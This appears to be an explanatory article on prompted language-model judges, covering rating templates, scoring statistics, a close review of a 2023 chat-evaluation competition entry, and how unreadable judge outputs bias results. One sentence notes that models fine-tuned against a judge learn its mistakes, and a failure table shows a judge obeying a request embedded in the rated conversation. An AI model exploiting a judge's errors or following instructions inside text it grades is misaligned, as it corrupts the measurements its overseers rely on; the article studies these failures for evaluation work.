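# Prompt fragility in language-model raters, and what few-shot examples and single-criterion templates do about it

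## How a language model is used to rate text

A language model is a program that continues text by repeatedly computing a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and picking one. When given grading instructions followed by a piece of writing, it continues with a grade. A model prompted this way is called a judge, or sometimes an autorater, automatic rater or "LLM-as-a-judge". Judges mostly grade the output of other language models, and people use them mainly because they cost less than human graders. RAND's *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, which compared grading methods on four expert-graded benchmarks, found cases where a judge matched or beat non-expert human graders for less than a thousandth of the time and money.

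The most familiar use is benchmark grading. An open-ended question has no answer key, so a judge decides how good an answer is, or which of two systems answered better. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, call this the dominant way of evaluating language models. Safety evaluators also use judges. In work for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, tested six judges on whether a chatbot's reply refused, was safe or carried warnings, among other criteria. Judges also supply training rewards. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026), from Meta, describes fine-tuning in which a model learns to raise the score a judge gives it. A bad judge does more damage in training than on a benchmark, because the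 model learns the judge's mistakes.

### From a chat turn to a recorded score

Take a single chat turn. A customer asks a gym's support chatbot how to cancel a membership before Friday, and the chatbot replies with a cheerful paragraph about the membership plans on offer. The gym's developers want to know how often replies miss the point like this, so they write a rating prompt:

| Part | Wording |
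|---|---|
| Instruction | You will read a conversation between a user and a chat assistant. Rate the assistant's last reply on one quality only. |
| Criterion | Relevance: the reply deals with what the user asked for in the latest message. |
| Scale | 1 = does not deal with the request; 2 = deals with part of it; 3 = deals with all of it. |
| Slot for the item | {conversation} |
| Output format | Answer with one digit (1, 2 or 3) and nothing else. |

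Everything except the slot is the template, which stays the same from one conversation to the next. Software inserts the conversation and sends the whole text to the judge. The judge generates a reply, ideally just a digit such as "1". A parser, usually a few lines of code that search for a digit, converts the reply into a number, which the pipeline stores. If the judge instead writes that the assistant was friendly but never explained how to cancel, the parser finds no digit, and the pipeline either drops the item or stores a fallback score that the developers set in advance. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) treats the whole chain as the measuring instrument, because the reported score depends on the choice of items, the judge model, the prompt, the text-generation settings and the parser, as well as on the replies under test.

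Templates used in practice are longer than this one. Google's *Set up a basic judge model (part 1)*, a tutorial for web developers, gives a prompt for judging company mottos that includes two few-shot examples, which are items shown with their verdicts. One example gives a FAIL to a family bank with the motto "YOLO with your money!" The judge must return a short rationale and then PASS or FAIL, in a fixed machine-readable format. Google prefers two labels to a ten-point scale because both models and people tend to give scores near the middle. The tutorial uses single-criterion templates, with a separate prompt for each quality it checks. A joint template collects several scores in one reply. It needs fewer model calls but allows the halo effect, in which a rater's impression on one criterion influences its scores on the others.

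Much of this design goes back to *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023), which had the model write its own list of evaluation steps from the criterion and then follow them. The paper's overview diagram shows how easily a flaw gets into such a prompt, since the criterion line gives coherence a scale of 1 to 5 but the steps below it call for a score from 1 to 10.

### One text at a time, or two

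The gym's prompt uses pointwise scoring, in which the judge sees one reply and gives it a number. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two replies to the same message and picks the better one or scores both together. Many judges favour whichever reply comes first (or second), a tendency known as position bias. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, therefore ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results.

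Pairwise comparison is suited to choosing which system to ship, but it doesn't show whether either system is good enough. Whether comparing pairs or scoring replies separately matches human preferences better seems to depend on the judge, at least among the 2024 models that Wang and colleagues tested. On RewardBench, GPT-4o picked the preferred reply 90.5% of the time when it compared pairs and 88.0% when it scored replies separately. Prometheus-2-7B, a small model built for judging, did better with separate scores on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot replies with human preferences. It reached 81.6% that way, and at best 75.4% when it compared pairs.

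### Sampled scores and probability-weighted scores

When the judge prints "2", most of what it computed is lost. Just before printing, it had a probability for each possible digit. Suppose that for one reply these were 0.1 for "1", 0.6 for "2" and 0.3 for "3". A sampled score is one draw from that distribution, so repeated runs would give 2 about six times in ten and something else otherwise. Developers can set the temperature, which controls the randomness of the draw, to zero; the judge then prints its most likely digit, 2, more or less every time. The probability-weighted score uses all three numbers:

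$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i p_i\, s_i}{\sum_i p_i} = \frac{0.1 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 2 + 0.3 \times 3}{0.1 + 0.6 + 0.3} = 2.2$$

Here $s_i$ is a value on the scale and $p_i$ is the probability of its token. A second reply with probabilities 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 scores 2.3, but under the most-likely-digit rule both replies score 2.

Liu and colleagues weighted the scores to reduce ties and because a single digit, often the 3 on a five-point scale, tends to receive most of the ratings. Their formula does not divide by the total probability of the score tokens. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) adds this division because some probability usually falls on tokens that are not scores. With the division, however, a judge that was 95% likely to start a sentence instead of printing a digit still gets a normal-looking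 score from the remaining 5%.

The evidence for weighting is fairly good. Wang and colleagues found that the weighted mean beat the most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons, and Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, also report that it usually does better. Weighting helps less when the judge writes out its reasoning before scoring, because the reasoning has already settled the score and the probability is concentrated on one value. Most of the providers in the study by Norman and colleagues also do not expose the token probabilities that weighting requires. The usual substitute is to ask for the score several times and average the results. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) uses eight samples per reply to estimate the same expected score.

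### Checking a judge against people

To check whether the judge's scores are meaningful, evaluators have people rate some of the same items and compare the two sets of scores. For example, people might give four replies scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, while the judge gives them 1, 3, 2 and 5.

Pearson correlation measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line. Here it is 0.83, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no linear relation. Spearman correlation does the same using ranks instead of scores, so only the order counts, and it is 0.80. Kendall's tau is based on how the judge and people order each of the six possible pairs of replies. They agree on five pairs and disagree on one, which gives (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Because the three measures give different values for the same data, a correlation from one paper is not comparable with a different kind from another.

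Spearman and Kendall correlations can move in opposite directions. When Liu, Iter and colleagues replaced weighted scores with plain integers on a set of news summaries, Spearman fell from 0.514 to 0.502 while Kendall's tau rose from 0.418 to 0.446. The researchers attributed the rise to ties and did not count it as an improvement.

A constant shift in the ratings doesn't affect any of the three statistics. A judge that rates everything exactly one point higher than people do still gets a perfect 1. Huynh and colleagues chose Kendall's tau partly for this tolerance, since judges often use a narrower part of the scale than people do, or a shifted one. This is sensible for ranking systems, but a team that ships whenever the average rating passes 4 also needs the ratings themselves to be accurate.

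For labels such as PASS and FAIL, the obvious statistic is the share of items on which judge and people agree. Google's *Build an expert judge* explains the trouble with it. If 90 of 100 items deserve a PASS, a lazy judge that always answers PASS agrees with people 90% of the time and catches nothing. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The observed agreement is $p_o$, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side uses each label. For the lazy judge both are 0.90, so kappa is 0. A judge that catches eight of the ten failures and wrongly fails eight good items also agrees with people on 90 items out of 100, but its chance agreement is only 0.77, so its kappa is 0.56.

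Real data can be just as lopsided. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested whether judges gave a reply the same verdict after it was translated into other languages. When judging whether replies to requests for advice in fields such as finance were refusals, two judges each gave the same verdict across languages 99.89% of the time, but their chance-corrected scores were 0.00. Almost none of the replies were refusals, so the near-perfect agreement was no evidence that the judges could recognise one.

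Kappa can also mislead when one label is very rare, because chance agreement is then close to 1 and a few disagreements can lower kappa to zero or below. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a test of coding agents, Gemini-3-Flash had kappas of −0.01 and −0.02 on two rare kinds of violation despite high raw agreement. Evaluators do best to report raw agreement, kappa and the number of rare cases.

A judge's measured agreement with people also depends on which people it is compared with. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, cites a judge that agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items and with the majority of experts on 51%. A single average can also hide variation between criteria. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), which concerns chatbot replies to users showing signs of psychosis, three judges had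 kappas of 0.75, 0.68 and 0.56 against the human consensus, but kappas on individual criteria ranged from 0.34 to 1.00.

### How rating prompts get written

To develop a rating prompt, someone usually drafts a template, runs it on a few dozen outputs, reads the verdicts that look wrong, then rewords the template and runs it again. Google's *Set up a basic judge model (part 2)* recommends 30 to 50 hand-labelled items and suggests 85% agreement as a target. hamel.dev's *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, a practitioner's guide, describes the same process built around a domain expert.

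The loop takes little effort and improves prompts. But 34 matches out of 40 (85%) is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 71% to 93%, and that range doesn't account for the prompt's author rewording it until those particular items came out right. Google warns about this overfitting and tells developers to hold back 20 labelled items for a final test.

Held-back items catch overfitting only to the extent that they differ from the items used for tuning, and they usually come from the same chatbot, with the same tendencies. When the cases later change, the judge's agreement with people can fall even though the judge model and the prompt stay fixed, which *PromptOps* (2026) calls "judge drift". A chat evaluation study had already found rating prompts fragile in 2023.

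### Usable, stable, valid

When a rating prompt fails, the first thing to check is whether the judge's reply contains a readable score. Format adherence is the share of the judge's replies that the parser can read in the requested form. A pipeline can hide low format adherence. In one experiment by Yang and colleagues in which judges debated each other, the software recorded unreadable first-round verdicts as "A" and kept no log, so nobody can tell how many of the A's the judges actually gave.

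A judge's reliability is the stability of its scores, and it has two parts. Repeat agreement is how often the judge gives the same verdict on an identical prompt, and rewording agreement is how often the verdict stays the same when the prompt is rephrased without changing its meaning. Neither requires human ratings, so both are easy to measure, and evaluators may be tempted to measure nothing else.

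Validity is the degree to which scores track the quality they are supposed to measure. Measuring it requires human ratings or known right answers, and the result is specific to the judge, the prompt and the source of the text. For example, among the 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench but second from last on JudgeBench, where the labels mark which reply is objectively correct.

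A judge can be very stable and still fail on validity. Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeat reliability in that study, 0.992 on MT-Bench. On the same benchmark it had the worst position bias: with every pair shown in both orders, an even-handed judge should pick the first slot about half the time, and Qwen's rate was 19 percentage points away from that. Its kappa on JudgeBench was 0.289, against 0.875 for the best judge. (The study used a single template, so how Qwen would have coped with rewording is unknown.)

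The gym could have the same problem with pointwise scores. Suppose its developers tune the relevance prompt on the old chatbot until the judge agrees well with their own ratings. They then switch to a new chatbot that opens every reply by restating the request, such as "You would like to cancel your membership before Friday", and then gives the same paragraph about membership plans. The judge counts the restatement as an answer and outputs "3" on every repeat and under every rewording of the prompt. Customers would give the reply a 1 because they still do not know how to cancel. The parser reports no errors, both agreement rates are 100%, and the gym's records show an increase in relevance.

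## The 2023 chat evaluation study that found rating prompts fragile

Early in 2023, a team at Charles University in Prague ran into a cruder version of the gym's problem. Their rating prompts did well on the conversations they had practised on, but on conversations from another chatbot the judge often returned no score. *Three Ways of Using Large Language Models to Evaluate Chat* (Plátek, Hudeček and colleagues, 2023) describes the failure and the three scoring methods they tried. The team built everything in two weeks for a competition and is open about its mistakes.

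### The competition

The competition was Track 4 of the eleventh Dialog System Technology Challenge (DSTC11). Research teams built automatic raters for chatbot conversations, and the organisers, Rodríguez-Cantelar, Zhang and colleagues, compared them on hidden data. The Prague team entered a task on robustness. *Overview of Robust and Multilingual Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (2023) gives the task's goal as scores that match human ratings as well on paraphrased conversations as on the originals. The task reworded only the conversations, so it did not measure rewording agreement.

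Each chatbot reply needed four scores:

- Appropriateness: the reply suits the preceding dialogue.
- Content richness: the reply is informative, with long sentences that mention several entities and use conceptual or emotional words.
- Grammatical correctness: the reply has no grammatical or semantic errors.
- Relevance: the reply stays on the topic of the last few turns.

For each quality, the organisers computed the Spearman correlation between a team's scores and the human ratings, then ranked the teams by the average of the four correlations. The human ratings came from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Rodríguez-Cantelar and colleagues mention in a footnote that agreement between raters was close to random without a hand-picked pool of workers. Noise in the human ratings lowers the correlation that even a perfect judge could reach.

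The test set had 2,105 turns, and 1,701 of them came from three chatbots that were not in the development data: BlenderBot 3 (679 turns), GPT-3.5 (560, which Plátek and colleagues call GPT-3) and ChatGPT (462). Entrants did not know this in advance. According to the call for participation on the LREC mailing list, the test data release and the entry deadline were both in mid-March 2023, so entrants had little time to notice that the conversations looked different.

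Another drawback of the development data was that its 24 datasets had their own rating schemes, so the Prague team had to convert the ratings into the four qualities by rules of thumb. The team also rated 156 turns from a small "rehearsal" set that the organisers had released early, and used them to choose models, templates and settings. In one rehearsal conversation, the chatbot's first answer is that pets would get in the way of its travels, but its last is that it takes its dogs and cats on trips. The team gave the last reply 4 for content richness and 2 for each of the other qualities.

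The researchers assumed that the 156 rehearsal turns were like the test set. When the organisers published the human ratings, the distributions of appropriateness scores in the two sets were clearly different. The rehearsal turns could show which template worked best on the rehearsal conversations, but they were little help in choosing one for the three new chatbots.

### Three methods

The simplest method was to send a hand-written rating prompt to an open model, one whose weights anyone can download. The team tried GPT-NeoX-20B, OPT-30B and TK-Instruct-11B with single-criterion templates, so rating a reply on all four qualities took four calls. Every template contained the same two examples from DailyDialog, one of the development datasets, and the team retested the template on DailyDialog after each rewording. For the competition, they took appropriateness and relevance scores from OPT-30B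 and content richness scores from TK-Instruct. Most of the outputs for grammar were malformed, so they submitted random numbers instead. The average correlation across the four qualities was 0.0807. If the random numbers contributed nothing, the other three qualities averaged only about 0.11.

Another method avoided parsing. The team reasoned that a model's embeddings (lists of numbers that it computes internally to represent text) might reflect the quality of a reply even when the text the model prints is useless. They trained a small neural network, called a regressor, to turn the embeddings into scores, so every reply got a readable score. The regressor did well on the development data but reached only 0.1742 on the test set, where its scores had little to do with quality. Plátek and colleagues attribute this to their own data preparation. They had not put the training ratings on a common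 scale, and those from one dataset ran from 0 to 2.2 instead of from 1 to 5.

The best method used ChatGPT with examples chosen separately for each reply. The team stored rated turns from four development datasets together with their embeddings. For each reply, software retrieved the stored turns with the most similar embeddings and inserted them, with their scores, into the prompt. The template asked for a number from 1 to 5, decimals allowed, and ended with the words "Appropriateness Score:" so that a number was the natural continuation. This entry scored 0.4190 and placed the team second of five.

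| Entry | Scoring method | Average Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| Winning team | ChatGPT prompts combined with trained models | 0.4890 |
| Prague team | ChatGPT with retrieved examples | 0.4190 |
| Third-placed team | Trained model, no prompting | 0.3833 |
| Organisers' baseline | Embedding similarity and text probability | 0.3387 |
| Fourth-placed team | Several metrics, plus LLaMA 65B with examples | 0.2697 |
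| Prague team | Regressor on embeddings | 0.1742 |
| Prague team | Hand-written prompts on open models | 0.0807 |

The baseline averages only two numbers, the similarity between the reply and the sentence before it and the probability of the reply under a small language model. It still beat two of the Prague team's three entries and the team that gave rated examples to LLaMA 65B, a much larger open model. The third-placed team beat the baseline without prompting, by training a model to give a sentence and its paraphrase similar embeddings (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2023, *Parallel Corpora Alignment Framework for Multilingual and Robust Automatic Dialogue Evaluation*).

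### Judges that continued the chat

The team would write a promising prompt by hand, then get malformed replies when they ran it on conversations from a different system. Typically the model had mistaken part of the conversation for an instruction and written the next turn of the chat. With the gym's prompt, a judge that failed like this might reply "Great, and do I get a refund for this month?" instead of the digit the parser needs.

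This is not very surprising for these models. GPT-NeoX and OPT were trained only to continue text, and the most likely continuation of a chat is more chat. TK-Instruct was also trained to follow instructions, and Plátek and colleagues noticed that models with such training kept to the format more reliably.

The pipeline recorded a fallback score of 3 for unreadable replies. The team considered the number of real scores the largest factor in the method's poor result, but did not report that number for any model, template or source. Readers therefore can't tell whether the judge failed on a tenth of the turns or on most of them.

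According to the same passage, single-criterion templates produced readable replies more often than joint templates, and adding examples made the output more reliable. Both claims, which readers are likely to take as advice, come from what the team calls informal experiments, reported without counts, on models that were already dated by the end of 2023.

### How the winning team used prompts

Mendonça, Pereira and colleagues (2023) described their winning entry in *Simple LLM Prompting is State-of-the-Art for Robust and Multilingual Dialogue Evaluation*. Their prompt was shorter than the Prague team's and had no examples. They gave ChatGPT the context and the reply, asked for a rating from 1 to 5 on one named quality, and added "Provide a single score and nothing else."

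ChatGPT occasionally continued the conversation here too. When it did, the winning team's software resent the prompt until it got a score, whereas the Prague team replaced missing scores with a constant. Resending can work even at temperature zero because ChatGPT's output still varied slightly. Over three runs on one development dataset, appropriateness scores had a mean absolute deviation of 0.0182.

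The winners submitted four versions, which show what prompting contributed. ChatGPT's scores alone, one per quality, reached 0.4427. Trained models alone reached 0.3320, slightly below the baseline. A weighted mix of ChatGPT's four scores reached 0.4756, and the full combination reached 0.4890. Mendonça and colleagues write that a day of prompt engineering had outdone months of work on their trained models.

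ChatGPT without examples (0.4427) thus beat the Prague team's ChatGPT with retrieved examples (0.4190), so a team could do well in this competition without examples. The comparison doesn't show that the examples did harm, because the two prompts also differed in wording and in the kind of number requested. The winners left examples to future work, as a possible way to calibrate the scores.

To predict human ratings of appropriateness, the winners' full combination oddly gave ChatGPT's grammar score more weight (0.185) than its appropriateness score (0.165). They had derived the weights from correlations with human ratings, so the grammar score must have predicted appropriateness about as well as the appropriateness score did. This looks like a halo effect, even though ChatGPT rated each quality in a separate call, but it may also be that good replies tend to be good in every respect. In the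 largest disagreements with human raters, the winners found that ChatGPT had mixed up content richness and relevance.

ChatGPT gave the lower score in all of those disagreements of more than three points. One reply about the history of tennis rackets named "weed" as a manufacturer. People gave it an average of 4.7 for appropriateness, while ChatGPT gave it a 1 and explained that the word might seem inappropriate.

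The win also covered only single replies. On whole conversations, the baseline scored 0.4800 and the winning team 0.3031, though the test set had only 59 conversations.

### Scores within a single chatbot

The Prague team's most informative result is a breakdown of their ChatGPT entry by source. Each figure is a Spearman correlation with human ratings:

| Source of the turns | Appropriateness | Relevance | Content richness |
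|---|---|---|---|
| Whole test set | 0.488 | 0.361 | 0.452 |
| BlenderBot 3 | 0.383 | 0.287 | 0.303 |
| ChatGPT | 0.122 | 0.060 | 0.181 |
| GPT-3 | 0.091 | 0.007 | 0.242 |
| DSTC10 Persona | 0.803 | 0.968 | 0.216 |
| DSTC10 Topical | 0.300 | 0.401 | 0.200 |
| ESL | 0.199 | – | – |
| NCM | 0.061 | – | – |

For appropriateness, the correlation is 0.488 on the whole test set but only 0.122 on ChatGPT's turns and 0.091 on GPT-3's. The pooled figure is higher because it also reflects the judge's ability to tell good chatbots from bad ones. The judge correctly gave ChatGPT's turns high scores as a group but could hardly tell the better ones from the worse. Plátek and colleagues conclude that judges of this kind can be used to compare systems but not to rate individual turns, especially turns from strong chatbots.

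A developer in the gym's position, who wants to find the replies that missed the point, needs to compare replies from a single chatbot, and this judge was weakest at that comparison. The developer could not have seen this weakness from a correlation of 0.488 on a mixed test set.

The figures for DSTC10 Persona may be high because the judge's examples resembled the test conversations. *Automatic Evaluation and Moderation of Open-domain Dialogue Systems* (2021) explains that this source takes its conversations from a dataset called PersonaChat, and two of the four datasets from which the Prague team retrieved examples also had PersonaChat-style conversations. But the organisers count only 112 turns from 28 conversations for both DSTC10 sources together, which is too few to tell whether the resemblance helped.

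Pooling also mixed human ratings made on different scales. Ratings for ESL and NCM, two older sets of short exchanges, ran from 0 to 1, while the other sources used 1 to 5. In a pooled ranking, the best possible ESL reply therefore ties with the worst possible BlenderBot reply. This mismatch raised or lowered the pooled correlation to some extent.

### The later experiment with examples

After the competition the team ran an ablation, an experiment that changes parts of a system to see what each contributes. It covered appropriateness only. They used a newer version of ChatGPT, from June 2023, and Llama 2 7B Chat, a small open model that had just come out. They also wrote two new prompts. The "plain" prompt worked with or without examples and had consistent line breaks. The "improved" prompt added further rewording, which the team had again tested on DailyDialog. In this table the percentages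 are the shares of replies that the parser could not read, where the team reports them:

| Judge and prompt | No examples | Two fixed examples | Two retrieved examples | Joint template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (June), improved | 0.4536 (0.01%) | 0.6136 (0.00%) | 0.5962 (0.00%) | – |
| ChatGPT (June), plain | – | – | 0.5462 | 0.5334, fixed examples |
| ChatGPT (March), original | – | – | 0.4880 | 0.3616, fixed examples |
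| Llama 2, improved | 0.3310 (0.04%) | 0.3756 (0.56%) | 0.3683 (0.36%) | – |
| Llama 2, plain | 0.3914 (0.98%) | 0.3551 (0.06%) | 0.3756 (0.65%) | 0.3710 (0.01%), no examples |

With two fixed examples, ChatGPT's correlation rose from 0.4536 to 0.6136. Retrieved examples did no better (0.5962), although retrieval had been the main idea of the team's best entry. The 0.6136 is for appropriateness alone, so it should be compared with the Prague team's own 0.488 for appropriateness, not with the winners' 0.4890, which is an average over four qualities.

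Examples raised Llama 2's correlation under the improved prompt and lowered it under the plain one. Its highest correlation, 0.3914, came from the plain prompt with no examples. Without examples, the improved wording lowered the correlation by 0.06, so it evidently did not help every judge. Plátek and colleagues give no error bars, but on about 2,100 turns a correlation near 0.37 has a standard error of roughly 0.02, and more if turns from the same conversation resemble each other. ChatGPT's gain of 0.16 is well outside that range, but Llama 2's differences are too small to support much of a conclusion.

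The percentages in the table show that ChatGPT's replies were almost always readable without examples, so better format adherence cannot explain its gain. The examples made its scores more valid. For Llama 2, readability and validity moved in opposite directions: examples made fewer replies readable but raised the correlation under the improved prompt, while under the plain prompt they made more replies readable but lowered the correlation.

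Yet the paper's conclusion is that examples help models generalise "especially with respect to fitting the desired output format". The ablation does not support this. The claim goes back to the informal trials with OPT and the other older models, where it may well have been true. (The percentages themselves are a little mysterious, since a single failure in 2,105 turns would already be 0.05%. The Prague team gives the size of the test set as 130,000 turns, a figure that the organisers' overview assigns to a Chinese development dataset, so it is unclear what they divided by.)

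The joint template, which asks for ratings of four qualities at once, did worse in every comparison, but only the Llama 2 comparison isolates its effect. With the plain prompt and no examples, Llama 2 fell from 0.3914 to 0.3710 when it used the joint template. In both ChatGPT comparisons, the examples also differed, because the joint prompts had fixed examples and the single-criterion prompts had retrieved ones. The gap was 0.126 with the original prompt and 0.013 with the plain one. The team also changed the version of ChatGPT between those two comparisons, so we can't tell which change nearly closed the gap. With a gap as small as the second, the team found the joint template attractive because it needs one call instead of four. They did not report how it affected the other three qualities.

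The study also did not break the new results down by source. Two examples raised ChatGPT's pooled correlation a good deal, but without that breakdown we don't know whether the judge also got better at telling one ChatGPT reply from another.

### The next challenge and newer judges

The next challenge in the series again tested prompted judges on unfamiliar chatbots. Mendonça, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* that its development data included the three-chatbot conversations from DSTC11, and that it tested entries on 120 conversations with six newer chatbots. Entrants could use only open models with fewer than 13 billion parameters. The organisers' own baseline ranked first, with an average correlation of just 0.1681. It used a joint template that asked Llama-3-8B to score ten qualities of a whole conversation. All the automatic judges rated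 the chatbot Mistral more favourably than people did, which the organisers think is probably why correlations fell so much between the development data and the test.

Small models are only part of the explanation for such results. Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso (2025), in *MEDAL*, tested much stronger judges, among them o3 and GPT-5, on 600 conversations in six languages between simulated users and eight open chatbots. The judges nearly matched human annotators at spotting false, repetitive or unintelligible replies. For replies that lacked empathy or common sense, even the best judges had an F1 score below 0.4. (F1 combines the share of real faults that a judge catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and 1 is perfect.)

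## When the judge does not return a usable score

Plátek and colleagues did not count the unreadable replies they blamed for the poor result of their hand-written prompts. A count of format adherence has to start from all calls sent to the judge, including those it refused. The result also depends on how strictly the developers define the requested format. If the gym's judge writes "Score: 2" when the prompt asked for one digit and nothing else, the score is clear but the reply breaks the rule. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, therefore reports both a strict compliance rate and a valid-verdict rate, which counts recognisable verdicts in any format.

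*Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) asked models for a verdict in JSON, a text format with named fields that software can read. Models with at least 1.5 billion parameters reliably included the JSON in their replies, but only a few consistently returned JSON alone.

### How replies go wrong

Format failures come in a handful of types. With the gym's relevance prompt they might look like this:

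| Failure | What the judge writes | What in the conversation sets it off |
|---|---|---|
| Continues the conversation | "Yes, please go ahead and cancel it." | The chatbot's last reply ends with a question |
| Obeys a request in the conversation | Three lines on the cancellation policy | The customer asked for the policy in three lines |
| Adds a preamble that gets cut off | "The customer wants to cancel before Friday, and the assistant" | A long or unclear exchange that invites explanation |
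| Leaves the scale | "0", "2–3" or "mostly relevant" | A reply that seems to fall between or below the points of the scale |
| Declines to answer | An apology, or nothing at all | The customer mentions an injury or a medicine |

In every row, something in the conversation triggers the failure, while the template stays the same. If the gym's old chatbot never ended a reply with a question, testing on its conversations would not reveal the first failure, but a new chatbot that always ends with "Shall I cancel it for you?" could cause it every day. Even a test on conversations from the right source can miss a rare trigger. If one conversation in 50 causes a failure, a test on 40 conversations has a 45% chance of including none that do.

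Published failure rates vary with the rated text. In *DrugClaw and DrugAudit* (2026), judges graded answers from a drug-information system with several modes. Between 47% and 50% of the verdicts on its "graph" mode were unreadable, compared with 30% to 35% for its "linear" mode. The paper attributes the higher rate to the graph mode's tendency to put many claims in one answer. In *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026), a large Qwen3 judge returned readable output in most settings but often failed to do so in Greek when the prompt asked it to reason step by step.

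*Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) gives a breakdown by type for seven judges, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4.1, that had to print one integer from 1 to 10. Between 0.9% (GPT-4.1) and 2.6% (Llama 3.1 8B) of the replies contained no valid score. GPT-4.1's most common failure was a verbal grade such as "high" (42% of its failures), while Qwen3-14B's was running out of room before reaching the score (47%). The limit was 16 tokens, enough for "Score: 8" but not for a sentence of explanation first. (The Qwen figure is hard to square with the paper's other numbers. It implies that about 0.85% of all replies were cut off before the score, but the paper says only 0.4% reached the limit.)

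### What the pipeline records instead

When a reply is unreadable, the pipeline can drop the item, ask again or record a fallback score. All three can bias the results.

Suppose people rank ten turns from worst to best and the judge ranks them in exactly the same order, so the Spearman correlation is 1.0. Now suppose the judge's replies on the two best and two worst turns are unreadable, and the pipeline gives those four turns the middle value. The four tied turns share the average rank, 5.5:

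| Turn, in human order | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's rank, all replies readable | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Judge's rank with fallback scores | 5.5 | 5.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

The correlation falls to about 0.44, although the judge put all the turns it scored in the right order. The size of the drop depends on which turns fail as well as how many. If the four failures had been the middle turns (4 to 7), the same fallback would have left the correlation at 0.97.

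A fallback score also distorts averages. If every reply from a chatbot deserves a 1 on the gym's three-point scale, but half of the judge's ratings are unreadable and the pipeline records a 2 for those, the chatbot's average is 1.5 instead of 1. A chatbot can therefore score higher because its replies lead to unreadable ratings.

Dropping the four turns in the example would keep the correlation at 1.0, but it would cover six turns instead of ten and would not show that the judge had failed on all the extreme cases. In *DrugClaw and DrugAudit*, graph mode came out best when the researchers dropped unreadable verdicts, but linear mode did when they counted each one as a "No". *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) lost 30 of 210 responses to parse failures, including every response to two of the questions. Its judge's error rate was 4.72% on the remaining verdicts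 and could be as high as 18.3% if all the missing verdicts were wrong.

Asking the judge again until it returns a usable score worked well for the winning team in 2023, but it can bias the results. Suppose a judge tends to write a long explanation when it would give a 1 and only a digit when it would give a 3. Retrying until a digit appears would then favour 3s over 1s. Different retry rules also make comparisons between judges uneven. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) discloses more about its retries than most papers do. Its software did not retry unreadable GPT-4.1 verdicts but requeued unreadable Gemini verdicts whenever a run resumed, and the researchers reran fourteen Claude prompts several days later.

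Pipelines with several rounds can also carry the previous answer forward. *Local Agreement Does Not Imply Global Consensus in LLM Panels* (2026) did this when panels of models repeatedly revised their estimates. In one Qwen trial, 37.87% of the recorded estimates were such fallbacks. A fallback makes a model look steady when it has returned nothing usable. The researchers logged the fallbacks, so they could check that their main classifications held despite them.

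Yang and colleagues could not do the same for the debates in their July 2026 audit of judge reliability, because their software saved neither the raw replies nor a flag for parse failures. It recorded "A" when a first-round verdict was unreadable and kept the previous verdict when a later reply was unreadable. The debates had produced the largest changes in the study. When the small Qwen3-1.7B debated the much stronger GLM-5.1, accuracy rose by 31.7 percentage points between the first round and the last. Pairs of similar ability gained between 0.5 and 5 points.

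Better arguments may have caused the big gains, but parsing could have contributed. Suppose a judge would be right on 90% of pairs, but 40% of its first-round replies are unreadable and are recorded as "A". If "A" is the right answer for half of the pairs, the recorded first-round accuracy is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 50% = 74%. If every later reply is readable, accuracy rises to 90% even if the judge's preferences stay the same. Small models are also the most likely to break the format. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), the smallest of seven models gave unreadable output in 23% of its ratings, compared with 5.8% across all seven.

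Yang and colleagues conclude that the debate results are only suggestive, and they ask for the records they lacked: the number of readable items, the parser's success rate, the fallback rule, the raw replies and the verdict from each round. When comparing single judges, they had sensibly tested neighbouring models only on items where both gave a readable verdict.

If some scores are missing, evaluators can at least report a range. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) measured how often judges changed their verdicts when the wording of a policy changed. Gemini Flash returned broken JSON on 153 of 735 pairs, so the paper gives one figure that leaves those pairs out and another that counts them all as changed verdicts. Counting them all as unchanged would give a figure lower than both. The range is sometimes narrow. For five of the seven models in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement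 Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, the way unreadable ratings were handled changed the error rate by less than two percentage points.

### Delimiters, parsers and constrained decoding

The easiest precaution is to mark where the rated text begins and ends and put the output instruction after it. *Inside the Unfair Judge* did this with lines such as "[The start of the response]". All of its templates had these markers, so its low failure rates don't show how much the markers helped.

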